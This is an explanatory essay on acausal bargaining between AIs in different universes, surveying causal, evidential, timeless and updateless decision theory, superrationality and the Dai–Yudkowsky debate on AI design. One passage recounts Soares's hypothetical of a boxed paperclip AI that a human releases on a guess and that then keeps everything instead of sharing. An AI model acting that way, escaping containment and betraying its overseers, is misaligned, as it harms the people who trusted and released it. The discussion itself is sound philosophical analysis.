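# Acausal bargaining between agents in different universes: why cooperation depends on whom an agent knows it is bargaining with

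## The prisoner's dilemma between agents who can never meet

Acausal bargaining means reaching and keeping a deal with another party purely by reasoning about that party, with no communication or causal contact. Each side works out what the other would agree to and whether the other would keep the deal, then acts accordingly. The subject is part of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It grew out of an old debate in that field over whether two people who reason alike should cooperate when neither can influence the other.

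A typical example involves two AIs in different universes. A universe here means any region that can neither affect the others nor be affected by them, such as a distant part of space, a quantum branch or an entirely separate world. One universe contains a friendly AI, which pursues what its human makers value, and the other contains an AI that wants only paperclips. Scott Alexander describes a trade between a similar pair in *The Hour I First Believed*. The paperclip AI leaves a small, undeveloped civilisation alone, and in return the other AI, which wants to protect all sentient beings, turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Each gives up little and gets something it values much more. Alexander published the piece on April Fools' Day and left himself room to say he was joking, but other writers have defended the same kind of trade seriously.

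All of this depends on there being other universes with agents in them. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, takes that premise from modern physics. It would be enough for space to be infinite, or for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches, to be right, and either may be the case. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that Oesterheld's paper launched, adds that the universe probably extends far past the part we can observe, and that a traveller leaving Earth at the speed of light would never reach most of it. In a large enough universe, it would be surprising if intelligence had arisen only once. Still, no one has observed such agents, and no one will if they are out of causal reach. The argument also needs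 the agents to care about places they can never visit. A friendly AI that put no value on a civilisation in another universe would have nothing to gain from a bargain with agents there.

### The payoffs

Suppose each AI controls some resources. It can defect by spending them on its own goal, for a gain of 1. Or it can cooperate by spending them on the other AI's goal, which gives the other AI 3 and itself nothing. In each cell below, the friendly AI's payoff comes first.

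| | Paperclip AI cooperates | Paperclip AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly AI cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Friendly AI defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The AIs play once, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discovered the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and that Albert Tucker named it.

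An AI's payoff is 1 if it defects, plus 3 if the other cooperates. Cooperating therefore always lowers an AI's own payoff by 1, and the other's cooperation always raises it by 3. In some prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. In the version that Douglas Hofstadter made famous, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. The additive version suits separate universes because nothing done in one changes what an action in the other achieves. A star's worth of material yields the same number of paperclips whatever the friendly AI's counterpart does in its own universe. This version assumes that each AI adds up what it values across universes. An AI that wanted no more paperclips once any one universe was full of them would need a different payoff table.

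A gift can be worth three times what the giver gives up, mostly because of diminishing returns within each universe. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where hardly any suffering remains. She can go on reducing it for a gain of 1, or she can build a flourishing society that agents elsewhere would value at 100. In another universe, an agent who prizes art already has a world full of interesting things, but it also contains a good deal of misery that she could easily relieve. The 3 in the table is a modest stand-in for gaps of this kind. It is measured on the recipient's own scale, so nothing so far requires comparing the value of one agent's goals with that of another's.

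### Nothing to enforce the deal

People who face a prisoner's dilemma in ordinary life usually have some way to encourage cooperation. If they will meet again, each can punish a defection next time; the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how well cooperative strategies can do in repeated play. If others are watching, a defector loses their trust. If there are courts, the two can sign a contract. Each remedy requires somebody to find out what a player did and then reward or punish that player, and neither step is possible between universes. The friendly AI could promise its star to the paperclip AI, but the promise would never arrive. There may not even be a fact about who moves first, but the order doesn't matter. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, points out that the players may choose at the same time or one after the other, so long as neither choice affects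 the other.

Players might still cooperate out of sympathy, so Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a case that rules it out. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, he complains that the usual stories ask readers to pretend to be selfish, which they can't do. Most people told about two prisoners, or two strangers playing for a few dollars, mind a little if the other player gets nothing, so their real preferences don't match the payoff table. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity must obtain jointly with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the maximiser gets two paperclips. If only humanity defects, three billion live and the maximiser gets none. If only the maximiser defects, nobody lives and it gets three paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and the maximiser gets one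 paperclip. The two sides have never interacted before and never will again, and the maximiser feels neither pleasure when it gains nor hurt when it is betrayed.

A game theory teacher objected in a comment on the essay that payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including sympathy for the other side, and that good textbooks say so. The objection is correct, and Yudkowsky did not dispute it. His point was that people don't feel the force of the dilemma until they see a case where the payoffs really do include everything they care about. His example is such a case. Almost anyone would prefer three billion lives and no paperclips to two billion lives and two paperclips, yet both sides do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The friendly AI's only possible reason to make paperclips is what it gets in return.

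### Playing against an exact copy

Whether there can be such a reason depends on how an agent ought to weigh a choice that it cannot influence but that resembles its own. Decision theorists test their answers on the extreme case, in which the other player is an exact copy. (Each copy wants the payoff for itself. Two copies that both wanted the same thing for the world at large would have no dilemma.)

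An agent that follows **causal decision theory (CDT)** picks the act with the best causal effects. It reasons that its choice can't affect what its copy does, and that defecting adds 1 either way. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) explains this with a diagram in which the calculation cuts every link between the agent's decision and the common causes that shaped both players. Without those links, defecting must come out ahead. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

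An agent that follows **evidential decision theory (EDT)** treats its own choice as evidence about the world and picks the act with the best expected outcome given that evidence. It cooperates because it can infer that its copy makes the same choice, and its payoff is 3 if both cooperate but only 1 if both defect.

**Timeless decision theory (TDT)** (Yudkowsky, 2010) reaches the same result by different reasoning. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recasts the idea under that name and compares the two players to a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, the other will too, though no signal passes between them. An agent that reasons this way sees only two possibilities, both players cooperating or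 both defecting, and prefers the first.

EDT and TDT can recommend different choices when two things are correlated for some reason other than shared reasoning. In the standard illustration, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will decide. They grant that more refined versions of EDT smoke too. So for a TDT agent, its choice and that of an AI in another universe have to come from the same reasoning, not just tend to match. The literature calls this a logical correlation.

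That notion is harder to define exactly than it seems from the calculators. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) models agents with diagrams in which the decision rule is itself a variable. In an ordinary physical diagram, the agent's rule does not cause the copy's, so choosing a rule instead of a single act does not by itself lead to cooperation. For cooperation to follow, the diagram has to treat the copy's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's, and doing that properly would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

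**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** goes back to a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm that knows its own source code, receives all its memories and sensory data as a string X, and must return an output. In the formal version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives, the algorithm ignores X at first. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs it computes

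EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the ways things could turn out, M(f, E) is the weight of E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is how good E is. It picks the best mapping, f*, and only then looks at X and returns f*(X). Against an exact copy with the same input, any mapping that returns "cooperate" does so in both places, so the UDT agent cooperates.

UDT can recommend a different choice from both CDT and EDT when an agent learns something before choosing. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. CDT and EDT agents would both see the value of agreeing beforehand but refuse to pay after tails, whereas a UDT agent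 pays.

News about the other player can destroy a deal. Oesterheld imagines a player in a twenty-person prisoner's dilemma who is about to post her vote to cooperate when a reliable postal worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT gives her no more reason to cooperate than CDT does. The same would be true if he had told her that all 19 were cooperating. If every player hears that nearly all the others will defect, nearly all of them defect, and the forecast comes true. If they had settled beforehand on cooperating whatever the postal worker said, they would have heard a more favorable forecast. An AI that simply predicts its counterpart's move and then responds to it has the same problem.

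A CDT agent that knows somebody will copy it tomorrow can bind itself today to cooperate, and so cause its copies to cooperate. But it must do this before it is copied, and an AI whose counterpart arose independently in another universe never had that opportunity.

### Whether the copy gives a reason at all

Lewis held that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because what a player does has no effect on whether he receives the other's gift. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take a visible thousand dollars as well. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she foresaw that the agent would leave the thousand. Lewis would take the thousand. Oesterheld, who disagrees with him, cites a survey of professional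 philosophers published in 2014 in which about 30 per cent would take the thousand and about 20 per cent would leave it.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, answers Lewis with a case close to the present one. His universe has two mirror-image halves, and in the other half lives a double who does exactly as he does. Leslie can't cause a bird to die there, but he can ensure that one does by throwing a stone at a bird on his own side. He calls this "quasi-causing" the death and thinks it is as good as causing it for getting things done. He then turns to the argument that defecting wins whatever the other player does. He replaces the double with an actor who tries to copy his every move but occasionally slips. The actor's choice is an effect of Leslie's, so everyone agrees that Leslie should cooperate. Yet the four-cell table of outcomes looks the same as before, with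 defection ahead in each column, so the table alone can't settle whether to cooperate.

Lewis's side can accept that and reply that the deciding factor is causation, which is present with the actor and missing with the double. The dispute is over whether a reliable connection that isn't causal can count as a reason to act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein take an engineer's position and argue that, whatever one thinks a person should do, somebody writing a program to play against a copy of itself should not write one that follows CDT. That seems right, and which program to write may be the more useful question for AIs. But their argument doesn't prove Lewis wrong about what is rational once the program is running.

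### Superrationality and its limit

Exact copies are rare, and the friendly AI and the paperclip AI are not copies. Hofstadter tried to derive cooperation from a weaker assumption, that both players are rational. In *Sanity and Survival*, a collection of his columns, Hofstadter (1985) argues that if the dilemma has a rational answer, it is the same for everyone, much as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each is better off if all cooperate, so cooperating is the rational choice. Hofstadter called players who reason like this superrational. Randomising doesn't help them, because with the payoffs in the table above, if both cooperate with the same probability p, each can expect 1 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1.

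Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to twenty friends, each of whom had to choose one move to play against all the others for real money. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Several cooperated for reasons other than his argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international magazine as a defector. Hofstadter blamed his friends for missing the argument. But the result also counts against his premise, because twenty clever people who read the same letter did not reason alike. Anyone who had relied on them to do so would have earned less than the defectors.

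Hofstadter acknowledged that his case for cooperating requires players who are rational, who rely on each other's being rational, who rely on each other's relying on it, and so on without end. A player who thinks her choice is independent of the others' should defect. Agents with different goals can still have linked choices, since an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants human welfare could think through this particular problem in the same way. But an agent has to know that the other reasons as it does. In Hofstadter's game, a letter to the players was supposed to supply that knowledge, though Oesterheld admits that even with such a letter he would not expect the others to match his choice with near certainty. Two AIs in different universes get no letter, so cooperating makes sense only for an agent that has some other reason to think its own cooperation makes the other's sufficiently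 more likely.

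## Unknown opponents and identified counterparts

How much more likely the other's cooperation has to become depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. In the game between the two AIs, cooperating brings 3 if the other cooperates too and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth 3p. Defecting brings 4 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, so it is worth 1 + 3q. The agent should therefore cooperate only if 3p is greater than 1 + 3q, which means

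p − q > 1/3.

The 1/3 is what the agent gives up by cooperating, 1, divided by what it gains from the other's cooperation, 3. If the other's cooperation were worth ten times what the agent gives up, a difference of 1/10 would be enough. A high p is not enough by itself. If the other cooperates with probability 0.9 when the agent does and 0.8 when it doesn't, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3.4.

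The same comparison works for any payoffs. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, R is what a player gets if both cooperate, P if both defect, T if it alone defects and S if it alone cooperates. Cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S and defecting qT + (1 − q)P, so the agent should cooperate if

p(R − S) − q(T − P) > P − S.

In an additive game, the other's cooperation is worth the same to the agent whatever the agent does, so R − S equals T − P and the condition reduces to p − q > (P − S)/(R − S). The game with Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 isn't additive, and its condition is 3p − 4q > 1. This means p must exceed 1/3 if q is 0 and 0.6 if q is 0.2, and no value of p is high enough once q reaches 1/2. In that game, the agent gains more by defecting against a player who would probably cooperate anyway.

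Lewis had stated the condition in terms of how reliably one player's choice predicts the other's. He averages the agent's confidence that the other player will match it if it cooperates and if it defects. That average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one, which is equivalent to p − q > r. With prizes of a thousand dollars and a million, a reliability just above 50.05 per cent is enough. The two AIs need a reliability above two thirds. Leslie, whose players stand to win a thousand or a million minutes of freedom, would still cooperate with an imitator who failed 35 or even 49 per cent of the time. A failure rate of 35 per cent makes p − q equal to 0.3, which is easily enough in his game but slightly too little for the AIs. How imperfect a resemblance can be and still give an agent reason to cooperate therefore depends on the stakes.

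### Copies, rocks and strangers

This table applies the condition to several opponents. "Always" means regardless of what the agent does. The conditional cooperators in the last two rows correctly predict the agent's choice and match it.

| Other player | p | q | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rock marked "cooperate" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
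| Rock marked "defect" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stranger with an even chance of cooperating either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stranger from a population with 60% who always cooperate, 30% conditional cooperators and 10% who always defect | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Stranger from a population with 40% conditional cooperators and 60% who always defect | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The example of the rock marked "cooperate" comes from Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares argues that agents following a logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT, cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, contrary to the view that they are friendly to one another by nature. Cooperating with a rock gets them nothing extra, so they don't do it. He makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which somebody fills both boxes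 regardless of what the agent will do. An agent that would take only one box in the usual problem takes both in this version.

A player with a mind can be in the same position as the rock. Suppose the paperclip AI has resolved to honour the trade whatever the friendly AI does. The friendly AI can trust it completely, but still does best by keeping its star. It has a reason to give up the star only if the paperclip AI would otherwise keep its own resources.

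The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rules for conditional players that differ in how they treat someone who always cooperates. David Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. Peter Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player would defect if it defected. Both cooperate with players like themselves and defect against a player who always defects. Against a player who always cooperates, Gauthier's rule cooperates and earns 3, while Danielson's defects and earns 4.

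Most strangers are more like rocks than like copies. An agent who knew only that six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated would put both p and q at about 0.3. For an EDT agent, p is slightly higher than q, because its own choice is also evidence about how people choose. Suppose that it regards itself as a typical member of the population and initially considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. Before it sees anyone else choose, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, and the difference of 1/3 leaves it indifferent between cooperating and defecting. After it has seen n others choose, the difference is 1/(n + 3), which for twenty friends is 1/23, or about 0.04. So learning more about a population can weaken the case for cooperating with someone from it. A TDT agent would count this difference only to the extent that it came from shared reasoning.

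This changes if the agent knows what share of the population are conditional cooperators. If a share s predicts the agent's choice correctly and matches it, p − q equals s, so s must exceed 1/3. The rest of the population act the same way whatever the agent chooses, so they raise p and q equally and don't affect the difference. If the conditional cooperators predict correctly only with probability a, the difference is s(2a − 1). If they make up half the population, a must then exceed 5/6.

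This explains the last two rows of the table. In the friendly population, nine players in ten will cooperate with a cooperator, but the agent has no reason to cooperate because too few of them would stop cooperating if it defected. In the hostile population, most players defect regardless, but enough of the others respond to the agent's choice to make cooperating worthwhile. Any agent would still rather play in the friendly population, where it can expect 2.8 instead of 1.2.

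It can be better to cooperate even with the rock. Soares imagines an agent that expects one opponent in ten to be a rock marked "cooperate". The other nine cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and the rock. With the AIs' payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone earns 3 each time. An agent that exploits the rock earns 4 from it but at most 1 from each of the others, for an average of at most 1.3. Cooperating with the rock is the better policy as long as rocks make up less than two thirds of the opponents. To choose the right move, an agent may therefore have to consider the other opponents it might have met as well as the one it faces.

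Soares credits this choice to logical decision theories in general, but it requires an updateless one. An EDT agent that learns its opponent is a rock sees that p and q are both 1, so it defects. A UDT agent keeps to the better policy and cooperates. It is unclear whether any real population is like this. Soares doubts that many minds would punish somebody for exploiting a rock. He would also weight opponents by the resources they control, so one rock that controlled half a region of space could outweigh many principled players with few resources.

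### What an agent can know about its counterpart

All the agents so far, except those facing a rock or a copy, have played an unknown opponent. They know only what is true of the population that opponent comes from. An identified counterpart is a player whose values and decision-making an agent knows well enough to predict how the counterpart's choice depends on the agent's. This prediction requires several kinds of knowledge, which don't all affect p − q in the same way.

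An agent needs to know that its counterpart exists, but this achieves little if the agent doesn't know who the counterpart is. If the counterpart exists only with probability e, the agent has to multiply both p and q by e, which scales the difference between them by the same factor. Even an exact copy is worth cooperating with only if the probability that it exists is above 1/3.

An agent needs to know the other's values to know what would count as cooperating. A friendly AI that didn't know what the other AI wanted might fill a star system with staples, and a paperclip AI would have no reason to give anything in return. The other's values also affect the payoffs, and so how large the difference between p and q must be for the agent to cooperate. But they don't make the other's choice depend on the agent's. A benevolent counterpart might be just as likely to cooperate whether or not the agent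 does, so that p and q are equally high.

Its decision procedure matters much more directly. A CDT agent in another universe defects whatever the friendly AI does, so p and q are both 0. An EDT or TDT agent might cooperate, but following the same theory isn't enough to link two decisions. Buhler's *Appendix* (2022) to an essay on superrational cooperation describes an agent, Alice, who accepts superrational reasoning but is unsure whether her decision is linked with Bob's. According to Buhler, she cooperates only if she gives enough credence both to superrationality and to the link. The link holds only if the players have compatible decision theories, draw similar conclusions from similar evidence, and in fact have similar evidence. Two EDT agents can fail to meet these conditions. If only one has concluded that their decisions are linked, that agent cooperates and the other defects.

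How the players arrived at their beliefs matters, as well as what they believe, because it affects whether a change in one player's reasoning would go with a change in the other's. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same decision theory will choose alike, but this doesn't show that one would have chosen differently if the other had. For example, an agent that believed its decision was linked with a rock's would cooperate, and the rock would "cooperate" too. Their moves would match, but the belief would be false, because the rock would do the same thing whatever the agent chose.

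Alice's uncertainty is easy to put into the condition. Let α be her probability that the decisions are linked, and Γ the probability that Bob cooperates if they aren't. If she cooperates, Bob does so either because of the link or independently of it, so p = α + (1 − α)Γ. If she defects, he can cooperate only if there is no link, so q = (1 − α)Γ. The difference is simply α, and Buhler finds that with the AIs' payoffs she should cooperate if α exceeds 1/3, whatever Γ is. If the temptation to defect is 5 instead of 4, she needs

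α > (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ),

which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as Γ goes from 0 to 1. In that game she also has to estimate how Bob would choose without a link, and Buhler leaves open how she should do it. In the additive game she can skip that estimate. Buhler treats a link as either present or absent, but the arithmetic is the same if Alice is sure of a partial link of strength α.

A counterpart's origin is indirect evidence of how it makes decisions. Two AIs built from the same code are likely to decide alike, and two agents that evolved or learned under similar pressures may reason similarly. It is harder to say whether two AIs' decisions can be linked because their designers reasoned alike when choosing their programs. An agent that already knew exactly how its counterpart decides would learn little more from the counterpart's origin.

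The counterpart's knowledge of the agent matters because its choice can depend on the agent's in two ways. It may reason the same way the agent does, as a copy would, or it may predict what the agent will do and respond to that prediction. A counterpart that knows nothing about the agent can't predict it, so their choices are linked only if they reason alike. The friendly AI and the paperclip AI may not reason very similarly, so their cooperation depends largely on prediction, which works only if each knows about the other.

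Suppose the friendly AI has a complete description of the paperclip AI and can see that the paperclip AI cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate. The paperclip AI, however, knows only that some AI exists, so it has to treat the friendly AI as an average stranger. Despite its willingness to cooperate conditionally, it will make the same choice whether or not the friendly AI cooperates. The friendly AI can predict that choice with certainty, so p and q are equal.

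Soares gives an example of the opposite failure, in which the other party understands the agent but the agent doesn't understand it. A human has a paperclip AI locked in a box. The human can't follow its workings but guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance it will hand over half the universe if released. That comes to a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for the next unfriendly AI, so the human opens the box. The AI then sees that the human was guessing and would have released any treacherous AI that looked the same from outside. Its choice about whether to share therefore had no effect on its release, so it keeps everything and ends up with twice as many paperclips as it would have had by sharing. The guess may have been a reasonable estimate for AIs that look like this one, but the trade could work only if the human's decision depended on what this particular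 AI would do.

Knowledge on both sides still doesn't guarantee a deal. Two players who cooperate only when p − q > 1/3 can each conclude that the other thinks the difference is too small. Both then defect, and each is right about the other. If each has good reason to think that the other will cooperate exactly when it does, both cooperate and are again right. So each has to know something about what the other expects of it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs that can read each other's source code can reach mutual cooperation without being identical, and without ever cooperating with an opponent that defects.

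### Correlation without causation

A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and deny that it bears on what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal decision theory replaces the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does with the probability that the other player would cooperate if the agent did. Players in different universes can't affect each other's choices, so this is just the probability that the other player cooperates. On this reading, the difference between p and q is 0 even for an exact copy, and the agent should defect.

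The objection based on the game against a copy is that this way of calculating gives weight to results that can't happen. The payoff of 4 that makes defecting look attractive would require the copy to choose differently from the player, and it won't. A CDT player will defect even if it works out beforehand that it will end up with less by doing so.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends causal decision theory against Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his example, a prisoner named Twinky and her clone each serve five years if both confess and one year if both keep quiet. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz thinks it would be irrational for Twinky to keep quiet. He accepts that two irrational Twinkies would serve only a year each, but in his view some situations reward irrational people.

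Defenders of cooperation take the shorter sentence as evidence that keeping quiet was rational. Schwarz replies that who does better depends on what one compares. Twinky always serves less time by confessing if the clone's choice is held fixed, but pairs of clones who keep quiet serve less than pairs who confess. FDT agents don't always do better either, since somebody might punish people for following FDT. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept, and he thinks the other side can't either. That seems a fair description of the argument over copies, because the defenders' argument shows that a CDT agent will predictably end up with less, but not that ending up with less is irrational.

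Critics of CDT have also challenged it with a bet about the past. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, and an agent must choose between two bets on the claim that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT seems to recommend Bet 1, because it has the better payoff whether the claim is true or false, and nothing the agent does now can change the past. But if the agent takes Bet 1, the claim is certain to be false and the agent loses $1, whereas an agent who takes Bet 2 wins $1. The case has the same structure as the game against a copy, but without the other player. Some causal theorists have amended their theory to deal with it, and there is disagreement over whether it is a genuine decision problem.

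Schwarz would instead get cooperation by making agents care about each other's payoffs. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, keeping quiet would be best whatever the clone did, and CDT would recommend it. In the game between the AIs, each would only need to value a unit of the other's payoff more than a third as much as a unit of its own. Schwarz offers this as a way to design agents that do well in a world like ours, and it may be good advice there. But it doesn't help the friendly AI, because making it value paperclips would change its goals.

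Those who reject CDT also disagree about what p and q are. In EDT, they are ordinary conditional probabilities, which are well defined. In TDT and FDT, they depend on what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a particular answer. Schwarz points out that the procedure gives only one answer, so supposing that it gives the other is supposing something mathematically impossible. In an ordinary proof by contradiction, anything follows from such a supposition, and nobody has a good general account of how to prevent that here. The problem is worse for counterparts that merely resemble each other. If a copying machine deleted a few of the copy's neurons at random, it isn't obvious how to calculate the strength of the remaining link between original and copy, even in principle.

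Philosophers haven't settled whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) considers the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents in the two cases know. If the objection succeeds, someone could leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and defect against another player in the prisoner's dilemma without being inconsistent.

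An agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is right might average the two theories' verdicts. Suppose it gives credence d to EDT and the rest to CDT, and counts a unit of payoff as equally important on either theory, which is open to dispute. Cooperating gains 3(p − q) − 1 according to EDT and always loses 1 according to CDT, so the average favours cooperating if d(p − q) exceeds 1/3. An agent evenly divided between the theories would therefore cooperate with an exact copy, but it would cooperate with any other counterpart only if p − q exceeded 2/3, twice the threshold for an agent convinced of EDT.

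## Designers who reason alike and programs that stay hidden

An AI that can't read its counterpart's program may still be able to infer what kind of program a designer would have written. If two designers reasoned alike in choosing what to build, their AIs' decisions might be linked even though neither AI has observed the other. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in August 2009, in the comments on Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which introduced what became UDT.

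Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT, and one commenter complained that people kept citing a theory nobody could read. Yudkowsky said he had been saving it for a doctoral thesis or some other publication, and that he also used the problems it solves to test would-be AI researchers. He congratulated Dai on finding TDT's key idea independently. A few days later he listed the theory's starting ideas in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

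In Dai's post, as in TDT, an AI treats the behavior of a logically equivalent program as a consequence of its own choice. The equivalence can also be partial, as when the other program matches the AI's only on certain inputs. So Dai allowed that a logical correlation can give an agent reason to cooperate, but he doubted that one exists between two people who design AIs separately.

### Omega's contest

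In Dai's test case, Omega, the powerful being who sets many of the problems in this literature, asks two people to design an AI each. Both designers are at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion. The AIs first face some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, Nesov's coin-toss problem in which a predictor asks for $100 on tails. They then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other, and neither can see the other's code. Each designer's payoff is their AI's total score.

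The solo problems rule out simply building a CDT agent. It would defect in the final game, but it would do badly in Newcomb's problem. Dai thought that each designer would want an AI that leaves the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem and still defects against the other AI. His argument has five steps:

1. The designers decide independently, because their minds aren't logically related.
2. The AIs only carry out their designers' strategies, so the designers are the real players.
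3. Since the code is hidden, nothing one designer writes can change what the other's AI does.
4. An AI that defects scores more than one that cooperates, whatever the other AI does. Each designer therefore wants an AI that defects.
5. Two TDT agents that know they are both TDT agents would cooperate. Each designer therefore has to add an exception for this game, or build something other than TDT.

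Dai supported the last step by asking how a TDT agent could defect here without an exception. It would have to believe either that the other AI doesn't run TDT or that their decisions are independent even though both do. If both designers use TDT, the first belief is false, and a designer would have to program it in. Dai couldn't see how the second could be true.

Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with both AIs cooperating. Dai replied that he would like them to, but the rules of the contest made mutual defection inevitable. He thought cooperation might become possible if someone found a way for AIs to prove what code they run.

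Hiding the code turns the designers' choice into a prisoner's dilemma of its own. Using the payoffs from the game between the friendly AI and the paperclip AI, each designer gets 3 if both leave TDT alone and their AIs cooperate. If only one adds an exception and the other's AI doesn't suspect it, the one who added it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both add exceptions, each gets 1. So whether to add one depends on whether the designers' choices are linked, and Dai's argument assumes that they aren't.

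### Doing what the designer would have wanted

Dai took it as an axiom that a good decision procedure shouldn't need exceptions, so he looked for a single rule that would produce the behaviour a designer wanted in every round. The rule he found, "exceptionless" decision theory (XDT), is that an AI should do what its creator would want it to do.

He defined this with an imaginary lookup table. When the AI receives an input, it considers its designer as he was while writing the code, with the same decision theory, prior beliefs, memories and goals. It supposes that he had unlimited time and computing power, and that he could have written a giant table with an output for every possible input instead of an AI. It works out which table he would have written and returns the output it lists for that input. A real AI could only approximate this.

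Suppose the designer follows CDT and writes his code before any of Omega's challenges begin. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor will examine the finished AI, so the designer programs it to leave the thousand dollars, which causes the predictor to put a million in the closed box. In the coin-toss case, paying looks like the best policy before the toss, so he enters "pay", and the AI pays even after learning that the coin landed tails. In the prisoner's dilemma, no entry affects the other AI, so he enters "defect". A CDT designer gets everything he wants in the contest without adding an exception.

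Dai conjectured that an XDT agent built by a TDT designer would behave like a TDT agent. If so, XDT doesn't determine whether the AI cooperates, because that depends on the theory its designer held. One commenter suggested calling XDT "pass the buck" decision theory.

The designer's entries in the table also depend on whether Omega has already made its prediction when he starts coding. Steve Rayhawk asked what the AI would do if the coin-toss game had begun before then. Dai first answered that it would pay, because he thought Rayhawk meant that Omega had tossed the coin but not yet made its prediction, so the code could still affect the prediction. Rayhawk meant that Omega had already predicted what the AI would do. A CDT designer would then reason that paying on tails costs $100 and can't bring about the $10,000, so he would enter "refuse". Dai agreed that the AI would refuse in that case.

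Another participant objected that human designers run on brains and don't follow any decision theory. Dai suggested that an AI could approximate its designer with a range of decision theories, priors and goals, to make it as unlikely as possible that the designer would want to add an exception. He said he wasn't claiming that this was good AI design. Yudkowsky thought that all the difficulty lay in the words "would want". In particular, he asked whose knowledge the AI should use against an opponent that might be modelling both the AI and its designer. Dai tentatively answered that the AI should do the calculation, but from what the designer knew when he wrote the code, and said he needed to think it through.

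### Predicting what other designers will do

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Dai's argument contradicts itself. Dai had worked out what a clever designer should do and concluded that all clever designers would do it. Yudkowsky objected that Dai couldn't apply the same logic to every designer and still call their decisions logically independent. The designers are physically independent because neither affects the other. But if they both defect because the same argument convinces them, both decisions depend on whether that argument is sound. Yudkowsky compared this to two civilisations in distant galaxies that factorise 123,456 and get the same answer.

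He also thought that whenever Dai predicted that the hidden programs would defect, Dai was guessing their contents. An agent can have some idea of what a program does without studying its source code. As a test, Yudkowsky imagined watching three such games between AIs from different civilisations. If both sides cooperated in all three, Dai would expect cooperation in the fourth. If both sides defected in all three, Yudkowsky would admit that he had been wrong. Either way, he and Dai would be treating the results as correlated.

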